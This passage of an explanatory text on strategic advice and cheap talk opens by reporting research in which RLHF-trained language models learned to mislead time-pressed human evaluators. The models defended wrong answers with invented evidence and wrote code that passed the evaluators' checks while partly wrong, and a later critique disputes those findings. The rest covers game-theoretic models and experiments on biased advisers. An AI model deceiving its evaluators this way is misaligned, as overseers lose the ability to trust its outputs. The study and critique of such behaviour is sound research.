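In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem among people with too little time to check everything. One small language model chose between two answers to each question about a long story and argued for its choice, and another wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, and the researchers compared their verdicts on 250 questions per task with the correct ones. The evaluators had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether the model had gone through RLHF before producing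 an output.

For the stories, the researchers tried two training signals, one based on general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgements of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
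|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. With the second signal, people judged the answers less accurately than chance. According to the evaluators, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was partly wrong.

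Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes that. Its review of the code concludes that major bugs made the training unrealistic and may largely explain a significant portion of the findings. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500, so the model usually lacked the information to identify the right answer. The scoring model received none of the story. The original team replied that developers often shorten texts in training, and that real raters have no time to check long ones either.

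Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the stories with general preferences, this time supplying the full text. Accuracy rose along with the training score, and they found no evidence for the original claim. They had also switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, which may explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two set-ups.

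In the original story experiments, the model could seldom raise its score by finding the right answer, so almost its only way to improve was to argue more persuasively. The manager who could buy false papers for 15 was in a similar position, because honest work cost him more than it could earn. The story results therefore show how far training can mislead people when honest improvement is nearly impossible. They probably overstate the effect for models that have the information they need to answer correctly.

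## Advice from an agent with a stake in the decision

The agents so far have wanted the principal to think well of them or their work, or sometimes to underrate them. An adviser who doesn't care what the principal thinks of it can still have a reason to mislead, because it wants a particular decision. Suppose the firm asks a consultant how large its plant should be, and the consultant also sells building services, so it would like the plant to be a little larger than the firm needs. The firm will never check the advice against the outcome or hire the consultant again, so concern for reputation doesn't affect the advice.

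The firm also makes no promises about how it will use the advice. After hearing it, the firm builds whatever size seems best. The consultant's messages are cheap talk, meaning that the consultant gives up nothing to send them and the firm cannot verify them.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can convey under these conditions. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) sets out in full the version with the simplest algebra. Let the state x be the plant size that is best for the firm, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the firm builds a plant of size a, it loses (a − x)². The adviser loses (a − x − b)², so it always wants the plant to be larger than the firm's ideal by its bias b. Let b be 0.05.

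### Why exact advice fails

If the firm believed exact reports, an adviser who knew that the right size was 0.40 would report 0.45 and get the plant it wanted. The firm could subtract 0.05 from every report, but the adviser would then add 0.10. Any code that let the firm work out the exact state would have the same flaw, because the adviser could always send the message for a slightly higher state.

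Vague advice can still be credible. Suppose the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the state, and the firm builds a plant sized for the middle of that interval. The adviser can no longer exaggerate slightly. To exaggerate at all, it has to claim the next interval up, which usually leads to a plant larger than even the adviser wants.

For the intervals to hold, an adviser whose state lies exactly on a border must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Its preferred size, xᵢ + b, must therefore be halfway between the two sizes that the firm would build:

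xᵢ + b = ½ × [(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ)/2 + (xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to

xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2. Three intervals of length L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 add up to 1 if L is 0.133, which puts the borders at 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, so the adviser can use at most three messages.

| Message | States in which the adviser sends it | Size the firm builds |
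|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| Large | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

An adviser who knows that the right size is 0.40 would prefer 0.45. It says "medium", which results in 0.30, because "large" would result in 0.733, which is further from 0.45. "Small" is the most precise of the three messages because it goes against the adviser's interest, so few advisers are tempted to send it falsely.

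The firm's expected loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it had no advice and built 0.5. But the same game has an equilibrium with only two messages, and it always has one in which the adviser conveys nothing. If the firm ignores whatever the adviser says, the adviser has no reason to make its words depend on the state, and if its words don't depend on the state, the firm is right to ignore them. Both sides expect to do better with three messages, but that alone does not guarantee that they will arrive there. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, offers a reason to expect it. If the adviser can also communicate in a way that makes misreporting slightly costly, the most informative equilibrium survives his test of plausibility, and the empty one fails it unless no other exists. (The original proof that interval equilibria exist contained errors, which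 Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired without changing the theorem.)

The adviser does not mislead the firm on average. After each message, the firm sets the plant's size to the average of the sizes that would lead the adviser to send that message, so the average plant size is 0.5, just as it would be with an unbiased adviser. The bias destroys information without getting the adviser a larger plant on average. This also hurts the adviser, whose expected loss is 0.018. The loss would be only 0.0025 if the adviser could commit to reporting exactly, but once it knew the state, it would want to break that commitment.

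The problem is worse when the adviser is poorly informed. In Ottaviani's extension, the adviser's private signal is correct with probability t and otherwise random. The firm then responds less to each message, and each interval must be longer than the last by 4b/t instead of 4b. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 whose signal is correct half the time can use only two messages.

A perfectly informed adviser whose bias is 0.25 or more can convey nothing. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that an unreliable channel can then help. Suppose the bias is 0.25 and one in ten messages of "large" arrives as "small". The firm knows that "small" may be a garbled "large", so it builds 0.25 after hearing "small" and 0.583 after hearing "large". Because the firm no longer responds to "small" with such a tiny plant, the adviser is now willing to send that message when the right size is below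 0.167. The firm's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.0625.

### When to hand over the decision

The firm could instead let the adviser choose the size. The plant would then always be 0.05 too large, and the firm would lose 0.0025, less than a sixth of what it loses by asking for advice. Ottaviani shows that in this model, the firm does better by handing over the decision whenever talk would convey any information. The table gives the firm's expected loss in thousandths, assuming the parties reach the most informative equilibrium when they talk.

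| Adviser's bias | Messages the adviser can use | Firm asks | Firm delegates | Firm delegates with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 60.8 | 40.0 | 29.3 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 46.7 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 54.0 |

With a bias of 0.27, the two sides disagree so much that the adviser can tell the firm nothing, but the firm still does better by letting the adviser decide. If its only options are to let the adviser decide or to ignore the adviser and build 0.5, the firm should ignore the adviser only when the bias exceeds 0.289.

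In the last column, the firm delegates the decision but sets an upper limit, an arrangement Holmström studied in 1977. The best limit is 1 − b, or 0.95 for a bias of 0.05. It binds only when the right size is above 0.90. The right size averages 0.95 in those cases, so the limit corrects the adviser exactly where the firm can do so without losing useful information.

Delegation works because it is a form of commitment. If a firm keeps the decision, it will use whatever it learns from the adviser to choose the size it prefers, so the adviser withholds detail. By giving up the decision, the firm promises not to use the adviser's knowledge against the adviser. A mediator in the revelation principle makes a similar promise, but delegation needs no mediator.

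Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that the principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If the firm already knew the right size to within a range of 0.15, it would lose only 0.0019 by building to the middle of that range. It would lose 0.0025 by delegating to the same adviser, with a bias of 0.05, so it should decide alone.

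Firms often delegate a decision but keep a veto. Dessein shows that keeping the veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An adviser who needs approval has to consider what the principal will infer from each proposal, which brings back some of the distortion found in cheap talk. Dessein also finds cases in which the principal does best by giving the decision to an intermediary.

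The advantage of delegation depends on the firm knowing the direction of the adviser's bias. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to want a plant 0.05 too large or 0.05 too small. Ottaviani constructs an equilibrium in which the adviser recommends the size it wants, but never below 0.05 or above 0.95, and the firm builds that size. A recommendation of 0.60 may come from an adviser who knows that the right size is 0.55 or from one who knows that it is 0.65, so the firm's best guess is 0.60. The firm loses 0.0023 on average, slightly less than it would lose by delegating without limits.

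### Clients who believe what they hear

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the firm works out what the adviser would say in every state. Ottaviani wrote his paper with funding from Britain's financial regulator, which worried about investors who don't do this. In his model, x is the right amount for a client to invest. The adviser earns commission, so he wants clients to invest 0.05 more than that. A fraction p of clients are sophisticated, and the rest invest whatever the adviser recommends. The adviser cannot tell the two groups apart.

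With any credulous clients at all, exact communication becomes possible. The adviser recommends

x + b/(1 − p)

and sophisticated clients subtract the exaggeration to recover x. If half the clients are credulous, the adviser adds 0.10. Sophisticated clients then invest x and credulous ones invest x + 0.10, so the average investment is x + 0.05, which is what the adviser wants. Exaggerating further would now cost the adviser something, because credulous clients would invest too much even for its taste.

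Sophisticated clients benefit from the presence of credulous ones because they learn the exact state, but each credulous client loses more when more clients are sophisticated. If education reduces the credulous share from a half to a fifth, the adviser raises its exaggeration from 0.10 to 0.25 to keep average investment at the level it wants. Each remaining credulous client's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.0625, and the average loss across all clients rises from 0.005 to 0.0125.

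This is a weak argument against educating investors. With one credulous client in ten, the adviser would have to add 0.50, which in many states would mean recommending that clients invest more than they have. Ottaviani suspects that the result may fail once the model rules out such recommendations. A more robust implication is that credulous clients give companies a reason to pay commissions. If every client were sophisticated, commissions would make advice vaguer without increasing average sales.

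### Evidence the adviser can hide but not forge

An adviser may have documents rather than just opinions. In a second research tradition, the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this tradition to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

Suppose the adviser always wants the largest plant possible. Its cheap talk would be uninformative, since it would say the same thing whatever the right size was. Now suppose it has an engineering study that proves the right size and can choose whether to show it to the firm. If the firm responded to silence by building 0.5, every adviser with a study showing more than 0.5 would show it. Silence would then mean that the right size was below 0.5, so the firm would build 0.25. Advisers with studies showing between 0.25 and 0.5 would then show theirs, and the firm would respond to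 silence by building even less. The process stops only when the firm responds to silence by building nothing and every adviser discloses.

Economists call this unravelling. In Akerlof's used-car market it prevented every trade, but here it lets the firm learn everything the adviser knows, despite an extreme conflict of interest.

The argument works only if the firm is sure the adviser has a study. Suppose half of advisers have none and cannot prove it. A silent adviser may then have nothing to show, so the firm responds to silence by building 0.414. Advisers whose studies show less than that stay silent, and the firm cannot tell them from advisers without studies. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa 2024) traces this objection to a 1994 paper by Shin. It also cites work by Dziuda in which the decision-maker does not know the expert's preferences. Disclosure is then never complete,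 but the expert volunteers some arguments against its own side to look honest.

Their own model concerns civil servants who advise a political leader and prefer the status quo to the changes the leader would make. The adviser can show the leader its evidence and collect a reward, or withhold it and leave policy unchanged. Better evidence moves the leader further, so a more competent adviser has more to lose by sharing it. Suppose the adviser wants policy to move only a fifth as far as the leader wants, and values the reward at 0.3 on the scale of its policy losses. Suppose also that the variance of the leader's beliefs about the right policy starts at 1.

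| Share of uncertainty the evidence could remove | How often the adviser discloses | Uncertainty actually removed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 68% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 54% | 8.4% |

The leader learns most from the least competent adviser. A rule that forces advisers to disclose what they know helps if their information is fixed. But if advisers choose whether to gather information, Denisenko and colleagues find that the rule can discourage competent ones from doing so.

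### Choosing the test in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers someone who decides what evidence to collect but must report all of it honestly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report the results in full.

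The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if an investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. Bayes' rule requires only that her posterior beliefs average out to her prior, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor decides how those beliefs vary around the average. Making the judge more than 50% certain of guilt wouldn't change the verdict, so the prosecutor includes as many innocent defendants among the convicted as that threshold allows.

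The judge chooses the best verdict given what she knows, but she gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she acquitted everybody without one.

The prosecutor gets 60 convictions only because he designs the test and is committed to reporting its result truthfully. If he could misreport the result, he would claim that every defendant had failed, and the judge would ignore him and convict nobody. If he instead knew who was guilty and could either prove it or stay silent, but could not design the test, unravelling would lead the judge to convict only the 30 guilty defendants.

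Real institutions fall somewhere between full commitment and none. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a leader who designs an official report but can sometimes secretly replace it with a message of her choice. If the prosecutor can do the same in a fifth of cases, he can offset the judge's suspicion by making the official test stricter, so that it incriminates only 2/7 of innocent defendants, and still get 60 convictions. This works until the chance of tampering reaches 3/7, when the official test has to be perfect. Beyond that, no test is strict enough to make up for the tampering, and convictions drop from 60 to none.

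### How people behave in experiments

In experiments on cheap talk, one person receives private information and sends a message to another, and both are paid according to what the second person then does. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found, as Crawford and Sobel predict, that messages conveyed less information as the two people's interests diverged. But senders revealed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Average earnings were still close to the prediction.

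Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants. One possible cause was that experimenters restricted senders to a short list of numbers. Minozzi and Woon (2024) tested this in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* by letting people write freely, and senders still conveyed excess information and exaggerated.

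People may reveal too much because they dislike lying, or because they misjudge what others will believe. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. The sender knew whether a colour was blue or green. If it was blue, both players did best when the receiver chose X. If it was green, the receiver's best choice was the sender's worst, so in equilibrium the messages should convey nothing. Senders worked in pairs and had to explain to each other how they thought they should play, which provided a record of their reasoning.

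The vast majority of truthful messages were the sender's most profitable choice given how they expected receivers to respond, though those expectations were often wrong. People who reported honestly in a separate task with no opponent were not reliably more honest in the game. Senders knew whether a round would count towards the other player's earnings, but this made no detectable difference to what they said. Truthful messages are therefore weak evidence of honest motives. Lafky and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Sutter in which many senders told the truth because they expected receivers to disbelieve it.

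*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested delegation as well as talk. Its 466 participants earned about 20 to 26 euros on average. A worker knew which of four situations had arisen, and a manager had to choose among three projects. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the worker's favourite project paid the manager 10, compared with 120 for the manager's own favourite. The researchers varied how likely this conflict was.

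| Chance of conflict | Link between situation and message (0 to 1) | Link between message and manager's choice (0 to 1) | Share of managers who set no limits when they had to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 66% |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 14% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 13% |

Workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, 2% to 12% were open about it, and most of the others lied outright. With a 60% chance of conflict, the prediction was that messages would convey nothing, so the observed link of 0.67 is far too high. The excess is less clear in the other two cases, where an equilibrium in which workers vary their lies at random predicts links of 0.78 and 0.70. These are close to the observed links, although the actual mix of lies did not match the equilibrium well.

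Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of credulous managers could explain why messages stayed informative. If some managers take messages literally, even a selfish worker has a reason to reserve the truthful message for when their interests agree. This resembles Ottaviani's result that credulous clients make advice more informative. But they also measured each manager's credulity and each worker's aversion to lying, and neither measure strongly predicted how that person played, so the explanation fits the overall pattern better than individual behavior.

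Managers who had to delegate set tighter limits as conflict became more likely, as the theory predicts. When they could choose between delegating and asking for advice, they often kept the decision, and their choice did not vary consistently with the chance of conflict. In a 2012 experiment by Lai and Lim, many managers also kept the decision in a game where the theory favoured delegating. This may be more reasonable than it appears, because the theoretical case for delegation assumes that advisers reveal no more than the equilibrium allows. When advisers reveal more, asking them is more worthwhile.

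## Advisers judged by whether their advice proves right

The consultant who also sold building services cared about the size of the plant and not about its reputation as an adviser. Many advisers care about their reputation instead. A forecaster, for example, may not mind what clients do with a forecast as long as they still think the forecaster is skilled. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *Reputational cheap talk* that honesty is often not the best policy for such an adviser, even though clients will eventually compare the advice with what happened.

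In their model, the adviser privately learns something about the state and sends a message. The firm later observes the state, whatever the adviser recommended, and uses both the message and the state to update the adviser's reputation. The adviser wants only to maximize that reputation. At first, the adviser knows no more about its own ability than the firm does.

### When an honest answer pays

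The adviser in the earlier example is right 90% of the time if able and 50% of the time if weak, and has a reputation of 0.50. If the firm believes that the adviser reports its findings, a correct call raises its reputation to 0.643 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.167, whatever it recommended. The adviser therefore does best to recommend whatever is more likely to prove right, even if its own study points the other way.

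An adviser who doesn't know its ability expects its study to be right 70% of the time. Let q be the prior probability that the plant will succeed, and suppose the study points to failure. The adviser still thinks success is more likely if 0.3q is greater than 0.7(1 − q), which happens when q is above 0.7. Likewise, an adviser whose study points to success still thinks failure is more likely when q is below 0.3. Honest advice is therefore possible only if q is between 0.3 and 0.7.

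Ottaviani and Sørensen write accuracy as (1 + t)/2, where t measures how informative the adviser's findings are, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty. If E(t) is the average of t, the condition for honesty is

(1 − E(t))/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E(t))/2

The prior can differ from one half by at most half the average informativeness. Here informativeness, t, is either 0.8 or 0 and averages 0.4, so the prior must be between 0.3 and 0.7.

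Now suppose four projects in five succeed, and the adviser's study points to failure. For the table, also suppose the firm takes the recommendation as an honest report.

| Recommendation | Chance that it proves right | Adviser's expected reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (honest) | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Go ahead (conforming) | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The adviser recommends going ahead whatever it finds. A firm that understands this learns nothing about the plant or the adviser from the recommendation, so the adviser's reputation stays at 0.50. The adviser gains nothing on average, because before doing the study it would also have expected a reputation of 0.50 from honesty. It conforms because, once it has an unwelcome finding, reporting it would lower its reputation with a firm that expected honesty.

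How much the firm loses depends on the stakes. If success would gain it 100 and failure would lose it 100, the firm should build even after an honest "stop", since the chance of success is still 63%. The adviser's silence doesn't harm this decision, although the firm loses a chance to learn about the adviser. If failure would lose 300 instead, the firm should build only if success is more than 75% likely. On average, it would gain 38 with honest advice but only 20 by building regardless.

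Even when the prior is between 0.3 and 0.7, honest reporting is only one equilibrium. In another, which exists in all cheap talk, the firm ignores the adviser. There is usually also a third, in which the adviser sometimes suppresses an unexpected finding. With a prior of 0.6, the adviser in this third equilibrium reports two-thirds of the findings that point to failure and recommends going ahead despite the rest. The firm knows that some "go ahead" recommendations are false, so it gives the adviser less credit when one proves right and less blame when one proves wrong. This makes "go ahead" just safe enough that an adviser whose finding points to failure is indifferent between reporting it and recommending going ahead.

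### Strong findings and weak ones

If there are only two possible findings, an adviser can misreport only by reversing its answer. Real evidence comes in degrees, so an adviser can also misreport by toning down its report.

Suppose success and failure are equally likely, and findings lie on a scale from −1 to 1. A weak adviser's findings are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. An able adviser's findings tend to fall on the correct side, and they reveal more the further they are from 0. At either end, they are as informative as before, so an adviser with a finding of 1 thinks success is 70% likely.

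If this adviser reports 1 and the firm believes it, the adviser's reputation will be 0.643 if the report proves right and 0.167 if it proves wrong, averaging 0.500. If the adviser reports 0.5, those figures are 0.583 and 0.375, averaging 0.521. The stronger report gives the adviser a slightly better reputation when it proves right but a much worse one when it proves wrong. When the firm believes whatever it is told, the adviser does best with a report about half as strong as the truth.

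Doubling every report would not help the firm, for the same reason that subtracting the bias did not help against Crawford and Sobel's adviser. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) prove in *Professional advice* that with findings of this kind the adviser can use at most two messages, so it can convey which way its evidence points but not how strongly. In the example, the firm puts the chance of success at 0.60 after a favourable report, while the adviser's own estimate may be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70. If the prior is too far from even odds, the adviser can convey nothing.

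The impossibility of full honesty extends well beyond this example. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when findings vary continuously and reveal anything about ability, full honesty fails for almost every prior and almost every way the adviser might value its reputation. They find two exceptions. In the first, the state is a point on a circle, such as a compass bearing, every bearing is equally likely beforehand, and abler advisers' findings tend to fall closer to the truth. The adviser then reports honestly because its finding is also its best guess. In the second, the state can take any value in a continuous range, and the adviser's finding is either exactly right or pure noise. The adviser then reports honestly because any other number would have no chance of being exactly right.

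Unlike the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, this adviser has no preference about the decision. It has reason to misreport because of how the firm judges ability, so the direction of the distortion depends on what the firm already believes. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, the adviser shifts its report towards the answer the firm expects.

For instance, suppose the public forecast for a product is sales of 100, the adviser's own study indicates 120, and the two are equally reliable. The adviser's best estimate is 110. If the firm expects the study's raw result, the adviser will want to claim that the study showed 110. A firm that believes this would average 110 with the public forecast and arrive at 105, counting the public forecast twice. A firm that allows for the distortion will not be misled on average, but the adviser can no longer convey everything it knows.

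### Advisers who know how good they are

An experienced adviser may have a fair idea of its own ability. Suppose each adviser knows whether it is able or weak, the firm doesn't, and the prior chance of success is again 0.8. An able adviser whose study points to failure now puts the chance of success at only 0.31, so it is willing to contradict the firm. A weak adviser knows its study is worthless, so it still puts the chance at 0.8.

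If weak advisers always conformed, only able ones would ever recommend stopping. The principal would then take anyone who said "stop" to be able, so weak advisers would say it too. In the most informative equilibrium, able advisers report honestly and weak ones report only some of their contrary findings, about 38% with these figures.

When advisers know their ability, a recommendation to stop raises the adviser's reputation from 0.50 to 0.58 before anyone knows the outcome. If advisers didn't know their ability, an honest "stop" would lower it to 0.34. The advice is also more useful when they know, because weak advisers withhold most of their worthless objections. The chance of success falls to 0.51 after "stop", compared with 0.63 if advisers didn't know their ability but were honest anyway.

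Advisers who know their own ability are still not fully honest, since each would like to claim the highest ability. Their self-knowledge can also reverse the distortion. If the firm expects them to state their overall estimate instead of their raw finding, they want to exaggerate, because able advisers hold more extreme views. But in Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, self-knowledge makes some informative advice possible however lopsided the prior is.

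The timing of a prediction can also reveal ability. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) study analysts who know their own competence and choose when to predict a future event. They find that earlier predictions are more credible. Any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, and a later one hurts it more, while staying silent gradually improves it.

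### Agreeing with the adviser before

Ottaviani and Sørensen built on two earlier models. In a later part of the paper that introduced career concerns over effort, Holmström considered managers whose ability lies in judging investments. In 1990, Scharfstein and Stein turned this into a model of advice in which two experts speak in turn. They found that the second expert could not report honestly, and they attributed this mainly to an assumption that able experts tend to see the same things. Agreement is then a sign of ability, and a shared mistake damages an expert's reputation less because the same evidence may have misled all the able experts.

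Ottaviani and Sørensen show that advisers will follow one another even without this assumption. Suppose the prior is 0.55, each adviser has a reputation of 0.50, and their errors are independent. The first adviser reports honestly. If it recommends going ahead, the chance of success rises to 0.74. That is outside the range in which honesty is possible, so the second adviser and every later one will also recommend going ahead, regardless of the results of their own studies.

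If the first adviser says "stop", the chance falls to 0.34, and the second can still be honest. A second "stop" lowers it to 0.18, and everybody after that says "stop". If the second says "go ahead", the chance returns to 0.55 and the process starts again with the third. Advisers following these rules settle on the wrong recommendation about 23% of the time, however many the firm consults, even though a hundred honest reports would leave almost no doubt about the right answer.

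### Advice that might look biased

An adviser may also worry about seeming partial. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to be thought soft on communism. If the analyst argued for better relations, officials might discount all of the analyst's later advice.

Suppose the firm needs advice on the size of its plant but does not know whether its consultant has a stake in the building work. Half of all consultants are unbiased and want what the firm wants, and the other half always want a bigger plant. Demand is equally likely to be high or low, and every consultant's study is right 90% of the time. The best size is 1 if demand is high and 0 if it is low, and the firm builds a plant whose size equals the probability it assigns to high demand. Assume for now that unbiased consultants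 are honest and biased ones always predict high demand.

| Consultant's prediction | Actual demand | Firm's probability that the consultant is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.47 |
| High | Low | 0.09 |
| Low | High or low | 1.00 |

The firm started at 0.50, so predicting high demand hurts the consultant even when the prediction proves correct, and predicting low demand helps even when it proves wrong. An unbiased consultant who finds that demand will be high must therefore choose between giving useful advice now and having the firm trust its advice later. It may lie so that the firm will listen to its honest advice next time, even though it doesn't care about its reputation for its own sake.

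With these figures, an unbiased consultant would rather lie only if the next decision is at least about 14 times as important as the present one, assuming that biased consultants care equally about both. Morris points out more generally that advisers are certain to stay silent to protect their reputation only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which is when silence does the least harm. But his analysis of the first decision applies whatever the adviser's reason for wanting to look unbiased. An adviser who hopes for public office may have much more to lose than influence over one later decision, and may then withhold advice on something important.

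If advisers care enough about their future reputation, their advice conveys nothing. Unbiased advisers predict low demand more often to distance themselves from biased ones, which makes a prediction of high demand look even worse. Biased advisers then have less reason to predict high demand, because doing so damages their reputation more and the firm hardly believes it. They start to copy the unbiased advisers, until the firm can't tell the two kinds apart.

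The firm might therefore do better if it could promise to forget past advice. Keeping track of past advice leads biased advisers to restrain themselves to protect their reputations and helps the firm learn which advisers to trust, but it may also make unbiased advisers hold back. Morris finds that the benefits can be larger or smaller than this harm. The harm depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. If biased advisers were equally likely to want a bigger or a smaller plant, neither prediction would look suspicious in itself, and unbiased advisers could be honest in this two-state example.

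In Morris's model, the firm knows how accurate its advisers are. Pavesi and Scotti (2017) find in *Good Lies* that when the firm is also unsure of its advisers' ability, strong career concerns can make even biased advisers honest, because a wrong recommendation makes an adviser look incompetent. But if biased and unbiased advisers are both honest, the firm never learns which kind it has. A firm that cares enough about future decisions may therefore prefer biased advisers to lie sometimes, because their mistakes reveal their bias. These lies help the firm most when advisers are very likely to be competent, because the firm then has little left to learn about their ability.

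### When a better reputation makes advice worse

Suppose instead that the firm knows the adviser wants the plant built and is unsure only of the adviser's ability. Concern for reputation should restrain this adviser, but Pavesi and Scotti (2014), in *Experts, Conflicts of Interest, and Reputation for Ability*, show that beyond a certain point the restraint weakens as the adviser's reputation improves.

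In their model, the adviser's payoff is

k × (firm's probability of success) + (1 − k) × (adviser's reputation after the outcome)

where k measures the conflict of interest. Let k be 0.25 and keep the accuracies of 90% and 50%. The table shows the priors at which each adviser can be honest.

| Adviser's initial reputation | Honest range with no stake in the decision | Honest range with a stake (k = 0.25) |
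|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.22 to 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 to 0.86 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.013 to 0.017 |

A better reputation always widens the range of success probabilities over which the firm can get honest advice if the adviser has no stake. If the adviser has a stake, the range widens at first as reputation improves, then shrinks almost to nothing. In that case, when success and failure are equally likely, the firm can get honest advice from the adviser with a reputation of 0.50 but not from the one with 0.90.

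An adviser with a higher reputation has more influence. With even odds, changing an honest "stop" to "go ahead" raises the firm's estimate of the probability of success from 0.30 to 0.70 if the adviser's reputation is 0.50, and from 0.14 to 0.86 if it is 0.90. A single outcome also has less effect on the firm's opinion of an adviser with a higher reputation. The gap in reputation between being right and being wrong is 0.48 for the adviser at 0.50 and 0.30 for the adviser at 0.90. After weighting, the adviser at 0.50 gains 0.10 in influence by lying and loses 0.14 in reputation, while the adviser at 0.90 gains 0.18 and loses 0.16.

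The stake also shifts the range of priors at which the adviser can be honest down, towards those at which the firm already expects failure. A biased adviser is most believable when the firm leans strongly against the adviser's favourite answer, because one recommendation is then unlikely to change the firm's mind and the adviser has more reason to protect its record. At a prior of 0.25, an adviser with a stake and a reputation of 0.50 can be honest, while the same adviser without a stake would simply agree that the plant will fail.

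The case against famous advisers depends on the assumption that each extra point of reputation is worth the same to every adviser. If clients paid much more for the most reputable advisers, an adviser near the top would have more to lose from a mistake than the table shows.

### An experiment with nested balls

Field data can seldom show whether advisers misreport, because researchers rarely know what the advisers privately believed. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) ran a laboratory experiment that controlled what the adviser knew. A computer drew a ball with a coloured shell around a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The adviser, called the reporter, saw only the shell, and the colour of the core was the state. The ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched, or an uninformative one, where the shell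 revealed nothing about the core. Neither the reporter nor the other player knew which urn it came from.

The reporter announced a shell colour. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the urn was informative. Reporters earned more when that estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was accurate. To keep the game simple, reporters could call an orange shell blue but not the reverse.

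Either 60% or 80% of the cores were blue. Shells matched cores 75% of the time on average, so honesty was a possible equilibrium at 60% but not at 80%. The main sessions had 94 participants, who each played 64 rounds and faced each proportion twice. The results below come from the second time, when participants had some experience.

Reporters planned to be honest 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue, and 37% when 80% were. The difference is in the predicted direction, but neither figure fits the theory closely. At 80%, the only equilibrium has no honest reporting. At 60%, honesty could have been an equilibrium, but reporters still planned to misreport about half the time. Individual reporters also differed widely. About 41% mostly misreported in both conditions, 30% were mostly honest in both, and only 15% switched from honesty to misreporting as the theory suggests. An aversion to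 lying may explain why some reporters were consistently honest.

Evaluators ranked the four combinations of report and core in the right order but misjudged how reporters behaved. The correct figures in the table are for an evaluator who knew how often reporters were honest.

| Report and core | Average estimate, 60% blue | Correct estimate, 60% blue | Average estimate, 80% blue | Correct estimate, 80% blue |
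|---|---|---|---|---|
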